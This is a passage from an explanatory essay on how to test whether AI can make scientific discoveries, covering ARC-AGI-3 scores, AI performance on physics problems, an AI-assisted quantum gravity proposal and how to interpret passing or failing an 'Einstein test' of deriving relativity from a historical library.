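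ARC-AGI-3 shows how large the effect of such software can be. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) discusses it alongside NewtonBench as a test in which a system has to learn about an unfamiliar world by acting in it. People can solve all of its environments. The best AI score at its launch in March 2026 was 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reported two scores from September 3: 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The standard score is the one to compare with other models. It shows that machines can learn the rules of a new world, though the environments are small and their designers made sure that people could solve them.

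### Exam problems and a theory without a test

Language models now do very well on difficult physics problems with definite answers. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in classical physics, quantum mechanics and cosmology. In some cases where its answers differed from the experts' solutions, the experts found that they had made the mistake themselves.

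Low scores on older tests may also have been misleading. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a study in which physicists at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that had been marked wrong. Only 12 contained real physics errors by the model. The rest were marked wrong for other reasons, such as faulty questions and incorrect answer keys.

The problems were unpublished, so these models couldn't look up the answers, just as they couldn't in an invented world. But the laws are either given in the problems or already well known, and the model works out what follows, as Einstein did when he calculated Mercury's orbit from equations he already had. The problems don't show whether a model could choose the hypothesis. John Sous, one of the Yale physicists, expects AI to do very well on any well-defined problem, however hard, and says that interesting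 physics starts when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it.

Open questions in physics have the opposite drawback, because there is no known answer to check against. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page approach to quantum gravity, developed with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. He claims it gives finite answers where such calculations usually give infinities, and reproduces Einstein's equations at low energies. Reactions were mixed, and the mathematician Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". As Science 2.0 explains, physicists already have several mathematical frameworks for quantum gravity and no experiment to decide between them. So another theory that fits all existing data can't show how well its author, human or machine, uses evidence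 to choose among theories.

### What success with a library would show

A machine that passed the Einstein test would have used much more evidence than three frames of a falling apple. If a token is about four characters long, talkie's library is about a terabyte, some 380,000 times as much data as the three uncompressed frames. Most of it has nothing to do with gravity, but a library of physics contains sentences such as "all bodies fall alike to within one part in a billion", which summarizes years of experiments by Eötvös and others in about 50 bytes. People designed those experiments, discarded the failures and invented the words that describe the results.

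A machine that passed would therefore have done roughly what Einstein did, since he had a library too. A pass would be strong evidence against Zahavy's view that language models can't make such discoveries, at least if the cut-off came before 1907. It would be very little evidence about whether a superintelligence could make the same discovery from webcam footage.

Testers could still use the test to measure how efficiently a machine uses evidence by varying the library. They could train one copy without any mention of Mercury's orbit, another without Eötvös's measurements and a third without Riemann's geometry, and see which copies still reached the theory. If a machine succeeded with much less than Einstein had, that would support Yudkowsky's claim that Einstein left a great deal of evidence unused. The same comparison is much easier in invented worlds, because the testers only have to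 reduce the number of experiments.

A failure would be harder to interpret. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports Elon Musk's objection that the test defines superintelligence, because Einstein was so exceptional among humans. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it. Suppose a machine with the necessary ability would pass 30% of the time, and one without it would pass 5% of the time through leaks or hints. A pass would then multiply the odds that the machine has the ability by six, but a failure would divide them by only about 1.4. We also couldn't tell from a failure whether the library held too little evidence or the machine had searched it badly.
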